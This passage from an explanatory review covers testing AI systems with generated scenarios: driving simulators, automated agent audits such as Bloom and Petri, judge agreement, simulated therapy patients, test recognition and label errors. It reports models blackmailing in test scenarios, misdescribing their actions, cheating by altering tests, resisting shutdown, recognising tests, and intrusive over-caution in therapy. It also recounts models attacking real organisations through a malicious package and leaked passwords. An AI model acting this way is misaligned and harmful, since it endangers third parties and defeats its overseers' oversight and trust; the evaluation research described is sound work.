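| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
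| Real car on an urban test track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 tests with the trained traffic, roughly 20,000 times as often as with natural traffic. After reweighting, the two crash rates agreed. Because the natural traffic was also simulated, this agreement shows only that importance sampling recovers the simulator's crash rate with far fewer tests. Checking whether real roads have the same rate requires pairing real drives with simulated ones.

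Liu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2023 study, addressed part of this gap in 2026. They gave simulated human drivers a chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, then adjusted the chances of different errors until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. These drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of data from Michigan. Because the researchers had tuned the simulator to crash statistics, this close match is weaker evidence of realism than a match without such tuning would be.

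Autoware then drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, with importance sampling applied to the traffic. Its estimated crash rate was about 3 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles instead of camera images, so this figure reflects its driving decisions but not perception errors. They describe simulating realistic sensor data and realistic human behaviour over long periods as unsolved problems.

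The same laps also probed for failures and exposed the roundabout fault, which the developers fixed after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on.

### When nobody knows the real frequency

Importance sampling requires knowing how probable an event is in the real world, and for many simulated events nobody knows this. Simulating such an event can reveal faults in a model, but not how often they will cause failures in use. For example, if a Waymo car failed in 5% of simulated encounters with an elephant, the company couldn't convert that figure into failures per million miles without knowing how often its cars meet elephants.

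Frequencies are uncertain even for events that companies must report. US rules require reports of crashes involving automated vehicles but not of the miles they drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) therefore estimated mileage from Waymo's public milestones. It arrived at about 116 million miles in four cities over a period with 648 reported crashes. By these estimates, there were about 10 crashes per million miles in Austin and fewer than 3 in Phoenix. If total crash rates differ this much between cities, a tester can't safely assume that a frequency measured in one city holds in another.

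Another approach does not use p. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a system. This avoids collecting large amounts of traffic data and could help compare two versions of the same software. But the researchers show that a crash rate is the volume of dangerous scenarios with each scenario weighted by its probability. Without the weights, an event that happens once a century counts as much as one that happens daily, as it does in coverage scores. The result can also depend on the choice of units, since measuring the gap in seconds instead of metres changes the proportions of the scenario space.

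### Exploding weights

Making some events more common makes others rarer, and a failure in one of the rarer events can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that, without the tester knowing, the motorway system also always fails in a certain layout of roadworks, which it meets on one trip in 1,000. The tester's new mix includes this layout only once in a million trips. If 100 testers each simulated 10,000 trips, 99 of them would never see the layout and would report about 2 failures in 10 million trips. The other would see one failure with a weight of 1,000 and report a failure rate of about one in ten, when the true rate is about one in 1,000. The method is unbiased, since the average over all 100 testers is right, but no individual tester gets a useful answer.

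If the new mix leaves out the roadworks, even the average is wrong. Feng and colleagues state that the estimate is unbiased only if q is above zero for every scenario that can occur in reality and in which the system can fail. The tester has to meet this condition without knowing in advance where the system fails.

Long scenarios make the problem worse because the weight of a trip is the product of the ratios for all the decisions in it. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds. If p exceeds q by 10% at every one, that vehicle's decisions alone give a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. Feng and colleagues change one car's behaviour at a few moments, so the ratio stays at exactly 1 for all other decisions.

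Liu and colleagues choose which moments to make more common by estimating when a human driver in the tested car's place would be likely to crash. An automated car may fail at other moments, which the method doesn't make more common. They cite a study that found no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour before more than 90% of automated vehicle crashes.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

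Adversarial search can find failures in situations that would never occur. In one crash caused by Feng and colleagues' network, a car cut in from the front right while another moved across from behind on the left and a third accelerated from behind on the right, boxing in the tested car until it crashed. Real drivers rarely coordinate like this. An importance-sampling estimate would give such a crash a tiny weight because its real-world probability is tiny. A search that rewards only crashes makes no such correction, so someone has to decide which of its findings matter.

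One way to keep the search realistic is to guide it with real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing dangerous scenarios are biased in how drivers behave, how vehicles move and which situations appear. The paper's simulator looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

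Testers can also check whether a good driver would have avoided a crash that the tested system didn't. If so, the system has a fault worth fixing. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe tests at Waymo that make this comparison using a reference model of driver behaviour. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced an automated model of a competent human response that testers could apply to thousands of scenarios.

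If the reference driver crashes too, the result is harder to interpret. In every simulated event from the reconstructed fatal crashes, Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury more than the human model did. A tester who discarded every case that a human couldn't survive might lose the cases that best distinguish one automated system from another.

A crash may also look unavoidable only because the simulation starts too late. The simulations in *Beyond the Benchmark* begin 1.2 seconds before the event, which is enough to test an emergency stop. But if a car has been in a truck's blind spot for half a minute, the driving mistake happened before the simulation began, and a reference driver placed in the same position would probably crash too. To find such mistakes, the tester has to start the simulation early enough for a careful driver to stay out of the blind spot.

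## Writing scenarios for language models and agents

A driving simulator computes each new moment from physics and a model of traffic. A scenario for a language model usually continues with more text, such as a customer's reply, a search result or an error message from a payment system. Testers therefore have another language model write this text during the test. They do this most for agents, which are language models that can use software tools to send emails, edit files or move money.

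### One scenario from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants an agent to answer customers' messages and make transfers for them, but its staff worry that a fraudster could talk the agent into sending money. A test usually takes six steps.

1. The tester describes the behaviour, for example "the agent transfers money for someone who hasn't shown a right to it". The description has to settle borderline cases, such as a transfer that the agent starts and then cancels.
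2. A language model turns the description into, say, 100 situations. In one of them, a man writes from his mother's account. He explains that she is in hospital and that her carer needs $4,000 today. The model also fixes background facts, such as the mother's balance and the bank's rules.
3. A language model plays everyone and everything the agent deals with. It writes the son's messages and the output of the bank's software. When the agent runs an identity check, the check fails.
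4. The agent replies and uses its tools as it would in service. The son grows more insistent, and the conversation continues until the money moves or it reaches a limit, such as 15 turns.
5. Another language model, called the judge, reads the transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appears, often from 1 to 10.
6. People score a sample of the transcripts without seeing the judge's scores, and the tester compares the two.

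The simulated software has to stay consistent. If an account balance is $6,200 in one message and $9,000 in a later one, the agent may make a mistake that it wouldn't make at a real bank. Some newer designs therefore generate all the background data before the conversation starts.

A program can replace the language-model judge wherever a simple rule can answer the question. For example, it can check the log to see whether the agent called the transfer tool. Judges are useful for questions with no such rule, such as whether the agent misled the son about what it had done.

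The human check matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the agent makes an improper transfer in 2% of conversations, and no log is available. The judge catches 90% of these conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will report a rate of 6.7% (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05), and nearly three in four of the flagged conversations will be false alarms. People who read only the flagged conversations would find the false alarms but not the missed cases, so the sample has to include some conversations that the judge passed.

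Anthropic uses a similar process to look for new kinds of failure. Its researchers think of settings where an agent's failure would plausibly do harm, write them up as simulated deployments and test several models in them. In earlier scenarios of this kind, leading models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage.

### From written questions to automated audits

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that language models could write tests in bulk. They used models to generate 154 datasets, many consisting of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model would want to avoid being shut down. Crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels. The tests showed that larger models more often repeated a user's views back to them. However, a model's answer to a question about shutdown is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the tools to prevent it.

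Later tools run whole scenarios. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates most of the steps above for one behaviour at a time. The user writes a configuration file, called a seed, with a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts and the choice of models. One model expands the description and writes the scenarios, another plays the user and the tools, and a judge scores each conversation. Bloom's main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

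The researchers ran Bloom on 16 models to test for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when told to, resisting shutdown, and favouring themselves when asked to judge fairly. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. Designing and generating the tests took only a few days.

Nobody knows the true rate of these behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on faults they had planted. They secretly instructed a model to behave oddly, for example to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation, and compared it with the same model without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was already about as common in the ordinary model. A quirk produced by instructions is probably easier to detect than one produced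 by training, so this result is weaker evidence that Bloom can detect subtle faults.

The elicitation rate is the share of conversations in which the behaviour appears, when those conversations are designed to produce it. The simulated user adapts to the model's replies, and the conversation ends once the behaviour appears. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in real use, but it can help a tester compare two agents under the same pressure.

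Anthropic's other tool, Petri, is for exploring. The tester gives an "auditor" model a short plain-language instruction, and the auditor invents the setting, plays the user and the tools, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an audit with 181 such instructions. Two auditor models from different companies ran each instruction on every model tested, and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores per model.

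Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best in this audit. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it when questioned. Anthropic cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. How often a behaviour appears depends on how many of the instructions could bring it out, which is largely arbitrary.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Version 3.0 separates the auditor from the model under test so that users can modify each. It also includes Bloom, so a tester can find a behaviour with Petri and then measure it with Bloom. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies will accept the results as neutral. According to the current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool has over 170 built-in instructions and the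 UK AI Security Institute's red team is a partner.

Broader suites generate tests for many properties at once. TrustGen, which a large academic team released in 2025, covers language models, image generators and models that take both text and images. It tests them for properties such as truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. One component gathers source material, a second turns it into test cases, and a third varies their wording and format. Its results showed significant progress in trustworthiness along with persistent problems.

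Because TrustGen can keep producing new cases, developers can't train a model on the exact questions. But if a model scores higher this year than last, the reason may only be that the new questions were easier. To rule this out, the tester has to run the old model on the new cases too.

### How far judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 language models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the transcripts are in exactly the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. The researchers had refined their instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which they think partly explains the ranking.

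With 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.86 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The correlation would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, and a mixture of extreme cases is easier to rank than a set in which most score 2 or 3.

A correlation also can't reveal a judge that is uniformly too strict. If a judge scored every transcript two points higher than people did, the correlation would still be perfect, but many conversations that people scored 5 or 6 would count as failures. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Claude Opus 4.1 and the people agreed most consistently on the low and high scores. The few large disagreements involved technical jargon or borderline behaviour, and neither side scored consistently higher in them.

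Judges also differ in how consistently they score. When the researchers had each judge score the same 50 transcripts five times, Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. Inconsistent scoring adds noise to every comparison, although a consistent judge can still be wrong every time.

Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom where success depends on objective correctness, such as whether code works, because the judge may be unable to verify this. They also don't recommend it for tests that change exactly one word between cases. The patient descriptions that differ only in a name or label need fixed templates, since a simulated user that improvises will change other details too.

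### What the generator adds to the result

The model that writes the scenarios affects what the test covers. Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions for a test of political bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The same system could look balanced on the neutral questions but biased on the slanted ones.

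Results also depend on which model plays the user. In another experiment, the researchers kept the scenarios and the judge the same and changed only this model. With most models in this role, the version told to become more cheerful scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary one on the 10-point scale, but with GPT-5 the gap was about 1 point. A team that used only GPT-5 could have missed this fault, which the researchers had introduced deliberately.

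Even how much the testing models reason can change the outcome. When Gupta and colleagues varied this in their test of self-favouring, three of the four Claude models moved considerably up or down the ranking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased throughout. Conversation length affected the ranking less, but longer conversations tended to lower the rates of self-favouring, because a model that had first favoured itself could later reverse that choice.

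Language models also tend to repeat plots. Bloom has a diversity setting that controls this. At 0.2, a set of 50 conversations contains ten different scenarios, each with four variations. Conversations that share a plot tend to end alike, so 50 of them carry less information than 50 unrelated ones. The usual correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of conversations, m is the number per plot, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same plot. If ρ is 0.5, the 50 conversations are worth about 17 independent ones. Without this correction, the tester's confidence interval would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

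Repeating a scenario is sometimes more useful than adding a new one. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that some brought out the behaviour nearly every time and others almost never. Scenarios with middling average scores varied most from run to run, so a tester who wants to know about a particular situation has to repeat it.

A judge may also favour models from its own family. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those written by other models or people, and that this tendency was stronger in models better at recognising their own writing. Bloom's published comparison used Claude Opus 4.1 at every stage to test both Claude models and their competitors. This doesn't show that the comparison was biased, but Petri's use of judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI is a better safeguard against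 this bias.

Using several judges gives less protection if they share blind spots. If two judges each miss 20% of failures, both will miss the same failure 4% of the time when their errors are independent, and 20% of the time when they always miss the same ones. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the true figure is likely to be in between. The tester can check by having people read transcripts that every judge passed.

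The same applies to the scenarios. If none of the models generates a scenario about a fraudster who has the customer's real passport, no generated test will cover that case. The bank's fraud investigators are a better source of such cases than a fourth language model.

### Simulated users and patients

Simulated users are often too cooperative. Most of the models that play them were trained to be helpful assistants, so they tend to state what they want clearly and answer every question. In 2025, Tarek Naous and colleagues found that better assistant models were worse at simulating users. They also trained a model on the users' side of real conversations. When this model played the user, GPT-4o solved 57.4% of maths and coding tasks, compared with 74.6% when an ordinary assistant model played the user. The 17-point gap shows how much the result can depend on which model plays the user, though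 neither figure measures GPT-4o's success rate with real people.

Testers have a strong reason to accept this problem when they test therapy chatbots. Testing a chatbot on real people in crisis would put them at risk, because it might mishandle them. Real transcripts are confidential, and they can't show how a patient would have responded to a different reply. With synthetic patients, testers can avoid putting real patients at risk and make the simulated condition as severe as the test requires.

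In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as therapists. They used 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy, in which a therapist guides a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder to recount the traumatic memory in detail, continuing even while upset, until the memory becomes less distressing. A panel of three language models scored the replies.

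All four models acknowledged the patient's feelings almost perfectly, scoring about 0.91 to 1.00. In the most severe cases, however, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for how appropriate their replies were as therapy, and two scored zero for following the treatment protocol. They calmed the patient down in the middle of the exercise, offered false reassurance or inserted crisis hotline details. These responses would be sensible in most conversations, but here they interrupt the treatment.

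Suhas and colleagues attribute this to the training that makes models agreeable and cautious. The pattern fits that explanation, though testing the same models before and after such training would give more direct evidence. The judges are less of a concern here than usual, because a judge that also favored comforting replies would have raised the scores and hidden the fault.

The researchers also gave the models 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a patient learns to challenge distorted thoughts, and 29 versions with more severe content. One model's task completion rate was 92% on the original exercises and 71% on the more severe versions. The second rate has a margin of error of about 17 points because it is based on only 29 cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

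Their evidence on realism is mixed. In an earlier comparison, real and synthetic exposure therapy sessions had almost the same readability scores (89.2 and 88.1) and similar patterns of turn-taking. But they differed significantly in how often and when the therapist checked the patient's distress, and in how the session was structured. Judging the synthetic sessions by their fluency would have missed these differences, which matter most to a clinician.

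This limits what synthetic patients can establish. If a chatbot tells a synthetic patient to stop an exercise that the protocol requires, a clinician can read the reply and confirm the mistake, whether or not the patient is lifelike. Claims about the patient's health are much harder to support. Suhas and colleagues cite a simulation in which 34.4% of conversations with popular character chatbots measurably worsened the user's mental health, but language models played the users and answered the psychiatric questionnaires. The result is a reason to study real users carefully, but it can't be used to predict how many of them will deteriorate.

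Grading can come closer to clinical standards. In another benchmark that Suhas and colleagues cite, licensed clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77 on a reliability scale, and a language model's scores agreed with their consensus at 0.81. Developers have begun to include such tests in their safety reports. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on mental health tests with adversarial simulated users.

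### Checking synthetic records of tool use

Some tests of agents use stored records instead of live simulation. Each record contains a user's requests and the correct tool calls and final output, which the tester compares with the agent's. A bank may generate synthetic records because it can't share its real ones with an outside tester, or because it has too few before the agent launches. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) provides three groups of measures for comparing synthetic records with real ones.

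| Property | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The recorded tool calls and outputs do what the user asked | The customer asks to freeze a card, but the "correct" tool call is a transfer |
| Fidelity | The synthetic records resemble the real ones | Real customers send nine messages on average and synthetic ones send four |
| Diversity | The synthetic records differ from one another | Most of the records are about a relative in hospital |

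Testers use a rule to check whether each record is valid if they can supply one, and a language model if they can't. An invalid record harms the test because an agent that does the right thing will lose marks on it.

To measure fidelity, SynAE compares how often each tool appears in real and synthetic records, among other things. Suppose the real records consist of 50% balance checks, 30% transfers and 20% card freezes, and the synthetic ones of 70%, 20% and 10%. The distance between them is half the sum of the differences, ½(20 + 10 + 10), or 20 percentage points. SynAE also compares which tool tends to follow which. This order can differ even when the overall frequencies match exactly. For example, an identity check might come before each transfer in real records but after it in synthetic ones. An agent that copied the synthetic order would send money before checking the customer's identity.

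Running agents on both sets of records gives two further measures of fidelity: the difference in success rates between the sets, and whether the agents rank in the same order on both.

For diversity, Wang and colleagues use the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct records in a set. It starts from a table K of the similarity between every pair of m records and is calculated as

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

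where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/m. If all 100 records are identical, the score is 1, and if no two have anything in common, it is 100. If they consist of ten unrelated plots with ten identical copies of each, it is 10. The score needs no real data, but it can't show whether the variety is useful. Random nonsense would score well.

Wang and colleagues tried the measures on three existing test sets of 200 to 260 records, which stood in for real data. They damaged the records in known ways, for example by blanking out 10% to 90% of the words and having a language model fill them in, or by making some records invalid. The measures detected fine differences in quality, but no single measure was enough. The experiment shows that SynAE responds to deliberate damage. However, existing test sets are tidier than a bank's own logs, so it is still unclear how well SynAE works on production data.

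The three properties can also conflict. A tester replacing confidential records needs high fidelity, but one adding fraud attempts that the bank has never recorded will lower fidelity on purpose, and should then look mainly at validity and diversity.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model reads everything in the scenario, including any signs that the scenario is artificial. If the model concludes that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition of a test evaluation awareness. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story, such as how a grader will mark the answer.

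The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to count how often it mentions them in its written reasoning. This gives a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without saying so, and OpenAI warns that models may stop putting such reasoning into words as training continues. Another approach is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it is real. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was often very sure of its answer and sometimes wrong, confidently labelling some real coding sessions as tests.

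Kissane and colleagues gave a judge one test transcript and one real one and asked which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked wrongly. If the judge couldn't tell the transcripts apart, the rate would be about 50%.

The researchers first measured the realism win rate on coding tasks in which the agent had to fix a bug but could not pass one of the required tests. They wanted to see whether it would cheat by altering the tests, which the user had forbidden. When Petri's auditor made up all the files and instructions, the realism win rate was 4.6%. When it could draw on real codebases, tool definitions and system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), the rate rose to 32.8%. The comparison transcripts came from one researcher's coding sessions, so a wider range of real work might give a different figure.

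Better materials helped much less when the plot was alarming. In one scenario, the agent learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with real materials, the realism win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the story with more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the materials raised it only to 19.3%. The implausible events revealed that the scenario was a test, and a tester can't remove them because the test depends on them.

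Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* makes the same distinction. Some clues that a scenario is a test come from the task, such as unusual authority or conflicting goals, and others from a careless setting, such as tools that contradict each other. To reduce the careless ones, the researchers rewrote the instructions and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. On Claude models, the two changes together lowered the rate at which models mentioned a test by a median of 47.3%. Rewriting alone lowered it by 21.7%, and the classifier alone by 37.2%. The researchers targeted clues that models mention, and they don't yet have firm evidence on whether models recognize tests without mentioning it.

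According to Meridian Labs, Dish, an add-on to Petri for coding agents, runs the model inside the software that developers use, so the model gets its normal system prompt and tools. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tools' responses. A newer technique, critique refinement, has the model under test criticise each draft message and choose the most realistic version. It roughly tripled the realism win rate for three recent models, but the rate remained below 50%.

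OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra card in September to state that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

It is less clear how recognition changes behaviour. In Kissane and colleagues' coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the realistic versions as in the artificial ones. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic ones, but the uncertainty was large. The researchers call this work preliminary and point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

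Anthropic's system cards for later Claude models report that suppressing evaluation awareness increased misaligned behaviour. In some other companies' models, lower awareness has coincided with less concerning behaviour. When researchers applied critique refinement, concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every model behaves slightly worse than it appears to in tests.

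Greater realism can also change what a scenario tests. In Petri 2.0, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative once the scenarios were more realistic. Anthropic's researchers had moved the opportunities for misbehaviour later and surrounded them with routine material. Their reading of the transcripts suggests that the drop occurred because some models overlooked these opportunities, which doesn't show that those models are honest.

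### Models that took real systems for a simulation

A model can also mistake reality for a test. Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. In about 1% of cases, the models wrote that they might be in a test. In ordinary conversation, this mistake may only make a model more careful, but it is more dangerous if the model concludes that its actions have no real effects.

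In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that this reasoning contributed to. An outside company had built cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access, and they attacked real organisations.

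In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional one.

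Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise, which made the incidents look mainly like operational mistakes. In its September assessment, Anthropic partly withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have relied on the models' own statements about what they believed.

To find out whether the belief mattered, Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw, much as a tester makes a controlled pair. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real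 system. They concluded that the original model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task.

A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once, but when the researchers reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

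The researchers then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet. Anthropic acknowledges this limit.

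Testers who tell a model that a scenario is simulated need not worry that it has recognized this without saying so, but they learn only how the model acts when told. If they do not say whether the scenario is simulated, they can at least test whether the model checks before doing something harmful and stops when the evidence is mixed. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets, but it has since added one to its pre-release tests.

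## Checking generated cases against reality

There are four things to check about generated cases, and a set that passes one check can fail another.

| Check | Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Is each case possible, does it show what it should, and is its label right? | People who can judge the cases |
| Collection | Does the mix of cases resemble the real mix? | Real examples |
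| Scores | Does a model score the same on generated and real cases? | Real examples with correct labels |
| Decisions | Do both tests favour the same model and reveal the same weaknesses? | Real examples with correct labels, and several models |

A tester looking for failures can rely on the first check alone. Estimating a model's accuracy also requires its scores on generated and real cases to agree, while choosing between two models requires only that the better one score higher. SynAE divides its measures for agents' records similarly.

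### Wrong labels

If 5% of a test set's labels are wrong, a model that answers every case correctly scores 95%. A model can score higher only by repeating wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a possible example among reward models, which score other models' answers. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the labels the researchers had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers may have trained it on the test or tuned it to do well on it.

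Wrong labels distort the results more when the tester is looking for failures, just as a judge's false alarms do when the behaviour is rare. If a model is right in 98% of cases and 5% of the labels are wrong, nearly three-quarters of the recorded failures will be caused by wrong labels.

People who build difficult tests often keep only the cases that existing models fail, which concentrates the errors further, as Guo found in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026). He used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, because other researchers had already rechecked their labels. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, the figure was 61%. The relationship is

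share of wrong labels among the images kept = πc/f,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the fraction of wrongly labelled images that the filter keeps, and f is the fraction of all images that it keeps. The filter kept only 3.8% of all images but about 21% of the wrongly labelled ones, and 0.111 × 0.21 / 0.038 is 0.61. Only 11% of the images it kept were what a test builder wants: correctly labelled photographs of a single object that no model could name.

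Researchers filtered generated images in the same way to build ImageNet-D, keeping those that four models failed to classify. When Guo applied this rule to the real photographs, 41.4% of the photographs kept had wrong labels. The error rate in ImageNet-D may be quite different, because its builders started from other images and checked them afterwards.

Tests of language models can inherit errors, since their builders often start from older tests or use synthetic pipelines. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* looks for suspicious labels with a statistical model of which systems answer which questions correctly. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no objective answer, compared with 3% of the others. A team with little time for checking could start with the questions this method flags.

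### Images that people can't recognise

Riccio and Tonella's *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) was the first study to have people check the output of several test generators. In the study, an image is valid if a person who knows the subject can recognise it and confidently label it, even if it looks unrealistic. For example, a digitally altered photograph of a dog may look fake but still obviously show a dog.

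The researchers ran five generators, including DeepXplore, on three image classifiers. Each generator produced images until the classifier had mislabeled enough of them. Every image was supposed to show either the digit 5 or a pizza. The researchers then recruited 220 people online and had two of them label each image.

People recognised most of the images, but often as something other than what they were meant to show. Averaged over the generators, only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed a 5. People found 90% of the house numbers from one generator, Sinvad, valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed a 5. The classifier may well have been correct when it labelled one of the others a 1.

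Riccio and Tonella also tried two automated validators, which passed 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Both use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. An autoencoder is bad at rebuilding images unlike those it learned from, so the validators treat a large error as a sign that an image is invalid.

This method made mistakes in both directions. The validators passed all of Sinvad's pizza images, although some were incoherent patches of realistic texture. They also rejected nearly all the house numbers from a generator that draws in black and white, although people recognised 46 of the 76 images on which the people agreed. The validators measure how closely an image resembles the training data, so a tester who filtered with them could lose a useful case just because the training data contain nothing like it.

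Better image generators have reduced the problem without removing it. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) describes a similar study with 364 people. It included a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. These are its results with the larger of two step sizes:

| What the images should show | Classifier failures found | Valid, according to two people | Valid and still correctly labelled |
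|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Ten kinds of animals and vehicles | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The share of recorded failures that were genuine was 86% for pizzas and 4% for house numbers. A count of the failures a generator finds is therefore nearly meaningless until people have checked them. More recent methods produce better-looking images, but these can still have the wrong label. People rated images from Weissl, Riccio and colleagues' *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) as up to 90% more realistic than those from earlier methods.

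Editing a real photograph is safer, but the edit can remove the object the test depends on. In a check of *DILLEMA* (2025), a tool that edits test images with a diffusion model, 299 of 300 images kept their label. For driving scenes, however, people confirmed that the pedestrians were still there in only 11 of 13 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 58% to 96%.

Some generators have a setting that trades variety for validity. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) studied one in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. The generator makes each image from a list of numbers, w, and the setting pulls that list towards its average, w̄:

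w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Lowering ψ from 1, where it has no effect, to 0.6 makes the generated images more typical. For handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 failure cases as valid at ψ = 1 and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6. The accepted images also became more alike, as the average visual difference between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Choosing the setting that gives the most valid images could therefore remove the unusual cases the tester wanted to find.

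*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes software that chooses which images a person should judge and learns from the answers, so people don't have to judge every image. The validator classified 97% of images correctly on average. If 200 of 1,000 generated images were invalid and the validator were equally accurate on valid and invalid images, it would keep about 776 valid and 6 invalid ones.

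### Comparing whole collections

A collection of valid images can still have the wrong mix. To check the mix, a tester compares the collection with real examples, preferably ones withheld from the generator. In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) compared 446 synthetic test images for drones with 194 real ones from five kinds of scene: fires, illegal fishing, illegal parking, water rescues and street vending.

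The synthetic images showed the right events, but the surroundings often differed. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real illegal-parking images and in none of the synthetic ones. Cars appeared in 70% of the real images and in all of the synthetic ones. The number of objects per image was too high in the synthetic fire and street-vending scenes and too low in the illegal-parking scenes.

The largest differences were in the size of objects. The researchers measured each object's size as a share of the image area:

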